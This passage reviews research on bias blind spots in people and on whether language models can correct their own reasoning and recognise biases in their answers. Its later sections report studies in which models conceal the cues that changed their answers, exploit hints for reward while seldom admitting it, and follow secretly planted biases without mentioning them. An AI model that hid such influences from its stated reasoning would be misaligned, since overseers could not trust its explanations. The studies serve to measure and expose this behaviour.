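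The researchers also offered some participants a cash bonus to judge honestly, and the gap remained. The bonus went to people whose judgement of bias matched that of another participant who had seen the same decisions. Such agreement is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for accuracy. If participants had known how biased their ratings looked and were only reluctant to admit it, the money should have narrowed the gap.

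People saw as much bias in other participants' decisions as in those of algorithms, and they thought that legitimate information, such as star ratings, had influenced their own decisions as much as the algorithm's. General suspicion of algorithms therefore does not explain the results well. People saw more influence on the algorithm than on themselves when the information was race, which most people do not want to use and may not want to admit to using. In *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (2024), Morewedge told Advanced Science News that people have self-protective motives for overlooking such a bias. The introspection illusion probably contributes too. Participants with the largest bias blind spots were the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm than in themselves.

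In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings they had just judged. The ratings were all their own, but were labelled either as theirs or as those of an algorithm trained on their decisions. People were more likely to change the ratings when they thought an algorithm had made them, and the corrected ratings were less biased. This is stronger evidence than the judgements alone, because changing the label led people to reduce a measurable bias in their own decisions. However, the lower average bias does not show how many fair ratings they also changed.

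These experiments made the bias easier to notice than usual, because the researchers named it in advance and showed participants many ratings together, where a preference for white hosts could appear as a pattern. Someone who has just turned down a single flat has neither advantage. The experiments therefore show that people who know what bias to look for acknowledge it more readily when their ratings are attributed to someone else. They are weaker evidence that this would help people discover a bias by themselves.

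### Discounting a good answer because it seems to be someone else's

Mislabelling whose answer is whose can also make people trust their own judgement too little. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used the same kind of switch with numerical estimates. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each estimate again beside one from "another participant" and could revise their own.

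The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice by calculating the weight of advice, which is the size of the revision divided by the distance between the original estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 60, sees an estimate of 80 and settles on 65 has moved 5 of the 20 years, a weight of 0.25. Averaging the two estimates would give a weight of 0.5. Earlier studies had typically found weights between 0.2 and 0.3.

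On the ordinary questions, the average weight was between 0.16 and 0.23 across the four experiments. The "other participant's" estimate on these questions was the correct figure. Participants had no way to know this, but moving further towards it would have made their answers more accurate.

On the swapped questions, the supposed advice was the participant's own earlier estimate. In the first experiment, with 99 people, someone who had estimated 65 for Brazil would read that she had said 76, a number the researchers had chosen, and that another person had said 65. The average weight of advice among people who missed the switch was 0.39, which would move her from 76 to about 72, still closer to the researchers' number than to her own estimate.

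The weight was higher than on the ordinary questions, perhaps because the participant's real estimate seemed familiar and people tend to believe statements they have seen before. In the second experiment, with 100 people, the researchers made both numbers familiar by swapping each participant's answers for Japan and Russia. The weight on the swapped questions fell to 0.26. Two smaller experiments, with 50 people each, gave 0.29 and 0.22. Between 16% and 32% of participants said they had noticed the switch, so these results exclude far fewer people than the logic experiments did.

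One common explanation for why people discount advice is that they know the reasons for their own estimates but not for anyone else's. This cannot account for the swapped questions, because any reasons that participants remembered would have supported the "advice". They might instead have invented reasons for the number that the screen attributed to them. In the last experiment, the researchers left less time for this by asking people to answer as quickly as possible. People discounted the advice just as much, but the time pressure was mild. They took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds without time pressure.

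The researchers propose that people discount what others tell them by default, because others may have different interests, and become more receptive only when they have reason to trust the speaker or hear a good argument. They call this vigilant conservatism. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments mainly provide evidence against other explanations and do not test the evolutionary claim directly.

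Vigilant conservatism also suggests another reading of the experiments with logic problems. Participants who rejected their own argument always kept the answer shown on screen as theirs. Some of them may have found no fault in the argument and stayed with what they took to be their own view. This could explain why they rejected so many sound arguments. It cannot by itself explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than sound ones, since a tendency to keep one's own answer by default should be the same whether that answer is right or wrong.

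### The cost to a reviewer who is usually right

Judging from the human experiments, a reviewer that mistakes its own work for someone else's should catch more errors but also reject more sound work. Whether its accuracy improves overall depends partly on how often it was right to begin with. In the two logic experiments combined, people who missed the switch rejected 67% of their arguments for wrong answers and 42% of their arguments for right ones. A reviewer with these rates that checks 100 answers, half of them right, would reject about 34 wrong answers and 21 right ones. If every rejection turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, as it did in the experiments, the reviewer would finish with about 63 right answers instead of 50.

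If 90 of the 100 original answers were right, a reviewer with the same rates would reject about 38 right answers and only 7 wrong ones, leaving 59 right. The gain turns into a loss once slightly more than 60% of the original answers are right.

The exact threshold would differ in other settings. In the experiments, people who rejected a wrong argument had the right answer in front of them, but most reviewers would have to work it out and would sometimes fail. A reviewer who doubts a sound answer may also recheck it and keep it, which the experiments gave people little chance to do.

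## Can language models correct their reasoning without outside feedback?

Chat models without special training rarely improve their answers to reasoning questions by reviewing their own work. They miss many of their errors and change some correct answers to wrong ones, so reviewing often lowers their accuracy. With training, reviewing can instead raise accuracy modestly. Reasoning models also improve a little by checking their work before they answer, though most of their checks only confirm what they have already written.

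### The early successes

In 2023, two groups reported that models could improve their work by criticising it. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, write feedback on it, and rewrite the answer using the feedback, for up to four rounds. In one example, a program added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The model wrote that this was slow and suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the revised program used. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, the average improvement was about 20 percentage points.

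The gains came mostly from tasks with many acceptable answers. GPT-4's score in a preference test of conversational replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On school maths problems, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of the answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source told the models whether an answer was wrong, the gain on maths rose to more than five points.

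In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) let a model attempt the same task several times. After a failure, the model wrote a note about what had gone wrong, and the software added the note to the next prompt. The researchers tried this on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Accuracy rose by 14% even when the model had already been given the relevant passages.

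However, the software compared each attempt with the correct answer and let the model retry only the questions it had got wrong. The notes helped, because a model that retried its failed questions without them solved none. The experiment shows that a model can improve after being told its answer is wrong, but the model did not have to detect the error itself.

Other parts of the same study used signals that would be available in practice. In a text-based game about household tasks, a rule triggered a new attempt if the model kept repeating an action and getting the same result, or took more than 30 actions. With this rule and its own notes, the model completed 130 of 134 tasks. Such a rule needs no answer key, but it works only where failure has visible signs, and a wrong answer to a maths problem usually has none.

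### The same models without the answer key

Huang and colleagues tested how much of the reported improvement depended on the answer key. They used HotpotQA and two larger collections, GSM8K (school maths) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). They first asked the model a question. They then prompted it to review its answer and describe any problems, and in a third prompt asked it to answer again using that feedback.

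In one condition, the software stopped this process as soon as the model's answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model could go through two rounds of review without this check, keeping or changing its answer each time.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with the key | Revised twice, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
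| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it, though some of the drops are too small to mean much. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each of the larger datasets, so its drop on CommonSenseQA was four questions. Its drop on GSM8K was 13 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

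The review prompt probably caused much of GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA. The wrong options in that dataset often look relevant to the question, and Huang's team suggest that asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards one of them. The wording certainly affected Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one review when the prompt told it to assume that the answer could be right or wrong and to report any serious problems. It fell only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. None of the three prompts the team tried raised accuracy for Llama 2 or GPT-4-Turbo.

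Huang and colleagues also re-examined one of the largest gains in Madaan and colleagues' paper, on a task that required writing a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts. The review prompt explained this requirement more fully than the first prompt did. With the original prompts, review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and review lowered the score to 75.1.

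### Counting what a review fixes and spoils

The effect of a review on accuracy comes down to simple accounting:

**new accuracy = old accuracy + share changed from wrong to right − share changed from right to wrong**

Both shares are percentages of all the questions. Changing one wrong answer to another makes no difference.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. On review, it corrects a third of its 30 wrong answers, gaining 10, but changes a fifth of its 70 right answers to wrong ones, losing 14. It ends with 66 right answers, four fewer than it started with. To break even, it could have changed no more than 10 right answers to wrong ones.

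As with the human reviewers in the logic experiments, a model that is usually right has fewer errors to fix when it reviews its answers and more correct answers that it could change to wrong ones. The early studies removed this risk by using an answer key, which made the last term in the formula zero.

When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers to GSM8K math problems without outside feedback, it changed about a quarter of them over two rounds. More of the changes went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell. Huang and colleagues conclude that this happens because models cannot properly judge whether their reasoning is correct.

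### Finding the faulty step and repairing it

If poor judgement is the problem, a model should do better once someone tells it where the mistake is. Tyen and colleagues tested this with their collection of annotated reasoning chains written by Google's PaLM 2. They asked five models to identify the first wrong step in each chain or say there was none. GPT-4 did best but was right for only 52.9% of the chains, and PaLM 2 was right for less than a quarter. The human annotators, who had no special expertise, agreed with one another almost perfectly on most of the tasks.

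GPT-4 often missed mistakes in PaLM 2's reasoning. Leniency towards its own reasoning cannot explain these failures, and changing the stated author would not help it find those mistakes.

Checking more thoroughly can introduce errors, because each extra judgement is another chance to raise a false alarm. When the researchers asked models to judge every step separately and write out their reasoning for each, the models more often reported mistakes in chains that had none.

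To test whether PaLM 2 could fix its mistakes, the researchers told the software where the first one was. The software discarded that step and everything after it. PaLM 2 then had up to eight tries to write a different step, and continued from there to a new answer. Knowing where the mistake was helped. Restarting there fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, while restarting from a randomly chosen step fixed between 5% and 22%.

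The paper's title claims that models can correct errors when given their location. This is fair as a comparison, but it overstates their success, since most wrong answers stayed wrong. PaLM 2 also didn't need to understand what was wrong with a step, because it only had to replace that step with a different one. The location came from human annotators, so it was outside feedback.

Even accurate error locations can lower accuracy if the model is usually right. On puzzles about people swapping objects, the procedure corrected 44% of wrong answers and made 7% of right ones wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a model with 50% accuracy would improve to 68.6%, but one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of about 87%.

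On longer problems, correcting an error may be as hard as detecting it. *ReFlect* (2026) tested a system that checks and revises long chains of reasoning, using 300 problems and two models of about 70 billion parameters. The revision step succeeded only 5–16% of the time, whether the feedback was a written critique, a set of rules or the output of a program. The checking step accepted 76–98% of wrong answers, but this range is hard to interpret because it includes a check based on the correct answers, which should have caught nearly all the wrong ones. The revision results do not depend on that range, and they suggest that a model can receive feedback about what is wrong with a long solution and still be unable to find the right one.

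### When self-correction works

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks when the feedback came only from prompting the same model. They identified three situations in which self-correction works.

A language model can correct its own answer without outside feedback when the answer splits into parts that are easy to check separately. If someone asks for a list of European capitals and the model includes Zurich, it can check whether each city is a capital, which is easier than producing the whole list correctly at once. Most reasoning problems don't split this way, because a later step may be wrong only in light of an earlier one.

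Models can also correct their answers when they get reliable outside feedback. The clearest example is software, where a programmer can run the model's code and return the error message. Kamoi's team consider this a fair test of correction because the model usually can't easily use the results of running a program before writing it. In the third situation, researchers have trained the model on a large amount of data to give feedback or revise answers.

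The survey mainly criticizes earlier experiments for mixing up three questions: whether a model can improve its best first answer on its own, whether it can do so with outside help, and whether the final result is better than other methods would achieve. Showing that a model improved a weak first answer doesn't settle any of them. The last question also requires a comparison with other methods that use the same computing time.

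Self-correction can be compared with self-consistency, which samples several answers to each question and takes the most common one. With three samples, Huang and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%. A single round of review also takes three calls to the model, but it lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 75.1% in their main experiment, which used a slightly different version of GPT-3.5. Debates between copies of a model also generate several answers, so they should also be compared with self-consistency.

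### A more favourable benchmark

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison, seems to contradict the survey. It compared 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven collections, and averaged the main results over several models. Madaan and colleagues' feedback-and-rewrite method raised accuracy on all six collections where it was tested, including from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K and from 75.1% to 81.8% on MATH, a set of harder maths problems.

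Results varied greatly by method. A version of Shinn and colleagues' method without outside tools lowered accuracy on GSM8K by nearly 19 points. The initial answers in the comparison also came from a plain prompt. When the researchers instead asked the models to reason step by step, without review, accuracy on GSM8K reached 92.0%, so review had no advantage there over a better first attempt. But on MATH, the step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy to 72.6%, so the gain from review on those problems needs another explanation.

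The most striking improvement was on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, where accuracy rose from 18.6% to 40.7%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so something other than weak reasoning must have lowered the first score, perhaps answers that the scoring procedure could not parse. The review may have fixed that problem instead of the reasoning.

Tie and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with chain-of-verification, in which a model checks its answer by generating and answering questions about it. Across three collections, Claude corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Both rates are much better than those of most earlier models.

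Self-review still brings little benefit when the first answers are good. On AQUA, a set of reasoning questions, Claude's first answers were right 81.3% of the time. It fixed 36% of its errors, adding 6.7 points, but changed 8% of its right answers to wrong ones, losing 6.5, for a net gain of about 0.2 points. The same calculation gives about 0.2 points for HotpotQA and nearly 19 for GPQA, though GPQA's first scores are hard to explain. The benchmark is evidence that newer models review their work more competently than GPT-3.5 did, and weaker evidence that an ordinary user would get better answers by asking for a review.

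### Training a model to correct itself

A model can also learn to review its work. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, a method developed at Google DeepMind. The model answers a problem, then is told that there might be an error and that it should correct any it finds. It receives the same instruction whether or not its answer is right.

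In one problem, the trained model had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n itself leaves a remainder of 2. It correctly reduced this to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, which leaves the same remainder, and got 4 × 6 × 1 = 24 and the right answer, 3.

The researchers first tried the simpler approach of training a model to imitate examples of corrections. They compared the methods using Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from MATH. The second and third columns of figures give the two shares in the accounting formula.

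| Training | First answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| Examples of successful corrections | 55.4% | 5.4% | 19.6% | 41.2% |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 53.6% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 54.0% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 54.2% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 64.4% |

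Training on examples of successful corrections made the model change its answers too often. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged made it change far fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it also fixed fewer wrong ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar weakness. A model can earn full reward in training by giving the best first answer it can and then repeating it, so training does little to teach it to revise.

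SCoRe discourages this shortcut. In the first stage of training, the model is rewarded for a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. In the second stage, it is rewarded for correct answers on both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. This bonus could encourage wrong first answers, but on MATH the first answers improved.

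After SCoRe training, review raised the model's accuracy on MATH by 4.4 points, whereas before training it had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems it changed from wrong to right rose by only 1.2 points, though the trained model also had fewer errors to fix.

In programming, by contrast, review raised accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, from 52.4% to 64.6%. The share of programs changed from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

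In another comparison, Kumar and colleagues found that a model skilled at repairing another model's programs did not improve its own. A Gemini model trained on wrong programs paired with right ones repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, almost as many as the SCoRe model's 60.6%. But when it reviewed its own programs on HumanEval, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while SCoRe's rose by 12.2. The two tests used different problems, however, and every program in the repair test was faulty, so a model could not lower its score by breaking a correct one.

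Practice on stored examples transfers badly, plausibly because a model's first answers, and therefore its mistakes, change as it learns. In experiments, the paired training made a model better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting the new ones it was producing. SCoRe avoids this by having the model practise correcting its current mistakes throughout training.

More recent training methods extend the idea. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models learned to judge whether their own solutions were correct. They also became better at judging other models' solutions and at recovering when researchers gave them a partly corrupted chain of reasoning to continue. *SVSR* (2026) describes a similar approach for models that reason about images as well as text. The trained model made more checks on harder problems, where they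 are most likely to help.

### Do reasoning models' checks change their answers?

Reasoning models can revise their work many times before the user sees an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how much this helps, using 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight openly available reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They had another model mark every place in each chain where a possible final answer appeared, then compared each answer with the next.

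When models rechecked an answer, they reached the same one more than 90% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of rechecks turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and improved accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful rechecking is, because a model that is usually right has few wrong answers to change. The share of errors removed is more informative. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, got 80.9% of the problems right when the researchers' software stopped it at its first answer, and 84.7% when it ran to the end. Rechecking therefore removed about a fifth of its errors, after allowing for any it introduced. This estimate is rough, since the software could misidentify the first answer, but the result is better than the losses in the 2023 experiments.

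*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports worse results for two open models. After reaching an answer, DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong ones, each time by changing the format rather than the reasoning. QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checking repeated the earlier reasoning and added little new information.

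Both studies looked at what happens after a complete answer appears, so they miss any errors that a model fixes earlier. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) included rechecks of intermediate results, and about 85–95% of these also confirmed what the model had written. But a long solution contains many steps, and correcting just one of them may be enough to make the final answer right.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that these corrections can help. It traced individual steps in chains of thought and identified cases where a model checked a step and explicitly corrected it. In these cases, 64% of the steps were right before the correction and 84% were right after it. The corrected steps were also more likely than the originals to contribute to a right final answer (20% against 5%). These figures cover only the steps a model chose to correct, so they don't measure how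 many wrong steps it left uncorrected.

Reasoning models may therefore owe most of their accuracy to better first attempts. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of their first answers rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the benefit from rechecking grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. The researchers also trained ordinary models on chains of thought, varying the proportion that contained a successful correction. Models that had seen more corrections were no better at making them, which fits the earlier finding that imitation teaches this skill poorly.

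### Which conclusions of 2023 still hold?

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet", the title of Huang and colleagues' paper, is now too broad. Gemini models could correct their reasoning after SCoRe training, and open reasoning models make small net gains on maths problems by continuing after their first answer. Neither needs the answer key while working, but both learned this from training that rewarded right answers or from examples produced by models trained that way.

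The narrower finding still holds for chat models without such training, at least on maths and question-answering tasks where their first answers are usually right. A general request to look for mistakes gives the model no new information about the problem and encourages it to change correct answers. Newer chat models change fewer correct answers to wrong ones, so a review can improve accuracy on questions they often get wrong. However, a better first prompt or a vote among several answers may improve it just as much.

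Tyen and colleagues concluded that language models have more trouble finding mistakes than repairing them. The evidence for this is good for short puzzles with clear steps, but weaker for long problems, where models also struggle to use accurate feedback.

Most of the evidence on reasoning models comes from maths problems and from open models released by 2025, so it cannot settle how well the strongest models of 2026 check themselves, especially on questions where no simple calculation would expose a mistake.

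## Can a language model tell that a bias has shaped its answer?

Language models often explain an answer without mentioning something that changed it. Telling a model to ignore a biasing fact does not reliably remove the fact's influence. Researchers can expose such a bias by changing the input and comparing the answers, but a model that rereads a single answer has nothing to compare it with. There is little good evidence on whether models also judge themselves less biased than others.

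### Why one answer is not enough

Suppose a company uses a model to score job applications out of ten. Danielle Price has six years' experience but has never managed anyone. Her application scores 7, and the written explanation is that her long experience makes up for the missing management role. A tester then changes only the name, to Daniel, and resubmits the application. It scores 6, and the explanation is that the experience is solid but the lack of a management role is a concern.

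Both explanations describe the application correctly, and a reasonable recruiter could weigh the facts either way. A reviewer who had only one of them could check every sentence and find no error. Unlike a wrong sum, which a reader can spot on the page, the bias shows only in the difference between the two scores, and an ordinary user sees just one of them.

Even the pair proves little by itself. Chat software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same application might score 7 on one run and 6 on the next. The tester would have to run each version many times, or swap the names on hundreds of applications and see whether the scores tend to move in one direction. To find out which score is off, the tester also needs a third version with no name or other sign of gender. If it scores 6, the name Danielle raised the score, and if it scores 7, the name Daniel lowered it.

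The same method works for the biases that psychologists study. *CogBias* (2026), a set of tests for language models, presents every item in two versions, one with a trigger for the bias and one without. In a test of anchoring, the model first answers whether the prevalence of a disease is above or below 80%, then estimates the prevalence. Its estimate is higher than when the first question uses a low number. The tests run without random sampling, and every task has a correct answer that a program can compute.

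People who use models to mark essays or moderate posts can run a simpler check by asking each question twice, with and without the text's source. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* suggests this and describes a study in which models judged identical texts differently depending on who had supposedly written them, with a strong bias against Chinese authors.

### A loan decision that turned on one sentence

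Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of comparison to look for biases that models do not mention. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved one and rejected the other. Its explanation for the rejection was that the applicant's debts were too large for their income, while its explanation for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same debts. It did not cite religion in either explanation.

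The software has one language model read 30 applications and propose attributes that might affect a decision, such as religion or a formal writing style. For each attribute, it then rewrites each application in two ways, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes it. Another model discards attributes whose rewrites change too much else. This step removed 42% of the proposed attributes. The model under test decides on both versions, and the software counts the pairs in which the decision flips.

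If the attribute made no difference, about as many pairs should flip one way as the other. For example, if 150 of 2,500 pairs flip towards approval when the application mentions a minority religion and 57 flip towards rejection, the net difference is 93 pairs, or 3.7 percentage points. The researchers found an effect of this size for Claude, which favoured applicants from minority religions. Where the decision flipped, Claude cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of responses.

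Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), the unmentioned biases shifted decisions by between 1.5 and 6 points. All 22 significant gender results favoured women, and all 21 significant results on race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The researchers warn that the direction could partly reflect other features of the applications, such as the jobs associated with female names. They use "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions and do not claim that every shift is unfair.

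To test the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain attributes without mentioning them in its reasoning. The software caught 85% of these planted biases and always got their direction right. But it can only find biases that the first model proposes, and its strict statistical thresholds probably make it miss small ones.

Reasoning models did not do clearly better. On loan decisions, the researchers compared QwQ-32B with a similar model without its reasoning training. Both models mentioned about 97% of the candidate attributes often enough for the software to drop them, and had the same number of unmentioned biases among the rest.

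xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned attributes most often, including one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Some of these mentions denied that the attribute mattered. On loan applications, Grok described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The software could count such a remark as a mention, although a model can call a fact irrelevant and still be influenced by it.

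### Do models mention the hints they follow?

Other researchers plant the influence deliberately so that they know what the model's explanation should include. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought did not mention them. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young credits this experiment with establishing the method.

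Those models predate reasoning models, whose long chains of thought leave far more room to mention a cue. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers that a hint had influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

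Chen's team also found that training models with rewards for correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. In a further test, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered a question first without a hint and then with a hint that always pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The table leaves out a sixth kind of hint, which only reordered the options.

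| What the hint claimed | Answers that switched | Share acknowledging the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

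The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, with individual rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge it more often. The models were least likely to acknowledge the hint about their own supposed earlier answer. The rate was also low for the professor's opinion, so the result doesn't show a specific tendency not to acknowledge the influence of their own answers. Young classes both hints as social pressure.

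These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but it is hard to say how much models have improved. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in the new experiment and 39% in the old one. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The measured rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. A second procedure searched the reasoning for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. It put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, compared with Claude's 53.9%. Reasoning that contains the words "the professor believes" mentions the hint but may still present the answer as independent work. For noticing a bias, what matters is whether the model admits that the cue changed its answer, not just whether it mentions the cue.

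A person who reads only the final answer learns even less. In a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. But the prompt asked the model to select one answer, and a short reply may leave out the background.

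Whether a model discloses a hint may also depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that mainly mentions cues that look suspicious will rarely warn readers about influences that seem harmless.

In these experiments the cue was in the prompt. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) instead inserted text into the models' chains of thought, such as a remark that the model should avoid naming Lincoln. The inserted text changed the answers, yet most models seldom mentioned it when explaining their answers, and they disclosed it least when it was blatantly inappropriate. People may fail to find a bias through introspection because it operated outside their awareness, but here the cause of the answer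 was in text the model had just processed.

### Measuring bias in a single case

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) takes a more direct approach. A researcher can give a language model the same case with and without an applicant's gender and compare the two answers. This isn't possible with a human recruiter, who can't forget the applicant's gender and decide again.

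They used 65 scenarios in which someone must decide whether to grant a person a loan, a promotion or something else of value. "Yes" always favours the person. Each scenario came in eight versions, covering two genders and four racial groups, which gave 520 prompts. A ninth version left out race and gender and used "they". The researchers did not rely on the one-word answer alone, but calculated how strongly the model leaned towards it:

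**response = ln(probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no")**

**bias in one case = response with race and gender − response without them**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the units are called logits. A response of 0 means both answers are equally likely, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1. Adding race and gender shifted Qwen's response by an average of 1.34 logits in either direction, and GPT-4.1's by 3.85. If a model had been evenly split between "yes" and "no" without this information, shifts of these sizes towards "yes" would raise its probability of saying "yes" to 79% and 98%, respectively. However, many of the shifts may not have changed the answer, because a model that is already almost certain to say "yes" can move by several logits and still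 say "yes".

A large average shift can also hide the direction of a bias. If a fact raises the response by two logits in half the scenarios and lowers it by two in the rest, every response moves by two logits, but the average effect is zero because the changes cancel out. The researchers therefore measured both how far responses moved from the blinded response and whether they consistently favoured a group. Both models favoured some groups over others.

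### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

Christian and Mazor tested the obvious remedy, which is to instruct the models to avoid the bias. In three conditions, they told the models not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, or to give the decision they would have made without knowing either. In a fourth, they included a version of the scenario with race and gender removed, presented it as the model's own rewrite, and told the models to imagine that they had never seen the original. The table gives the average distance from the blinded response, in logits.

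| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only the rewritten version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the responses further from the blinded ones. The first three partly reduced the preferences for particular groups, although both models still favoured Black people under all three. With the rewritten version, the researchers could no longer detect a preference by race or gender, so someone who checked only group averages would have considered it a success, but the individual decisions were still far from the blinded ones.

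Some corrections overshot and reversed the bias. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 leaned towards male applicants by an average of 0.67 logits. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicants' gender, it leaned towards female applicants by 1.95. In the same scenario, Qwen slightly favoured women until the researchers told it not to discriminate, and then it favoured men.

Part of the gap may come from the wording of the instructions. Rewording a prompt can shift a model's answers for reasons unrelated to race or gender, and several of these instructions made "yes" more likely for every group. The models also had to answer in one word, without first writing out any reasoning. The instructions failed to reproduce a blinded decision in this experiment, but a reasoning model that could work through the case first might come closer.

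### Consulting a copy that never saw the fact

The researchers then gave both models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. The copy received only that prompt, so a model could ask it for a decision without mentioning race or gender.

The models seldom used the tool. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When asked what they would have decided without knowing, Qwen used it 8% of the time and GPT-4.1 35%. When told not to discriminate, Qwen used it 1% of the time and GPT-4.1 never did. They also made mistakes in hiding the information. Under the two instructions that prompted most of the calls, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender but left gendered pronouns in 18–33% of its messages to the copy, and Qwen left them in 65–78%.

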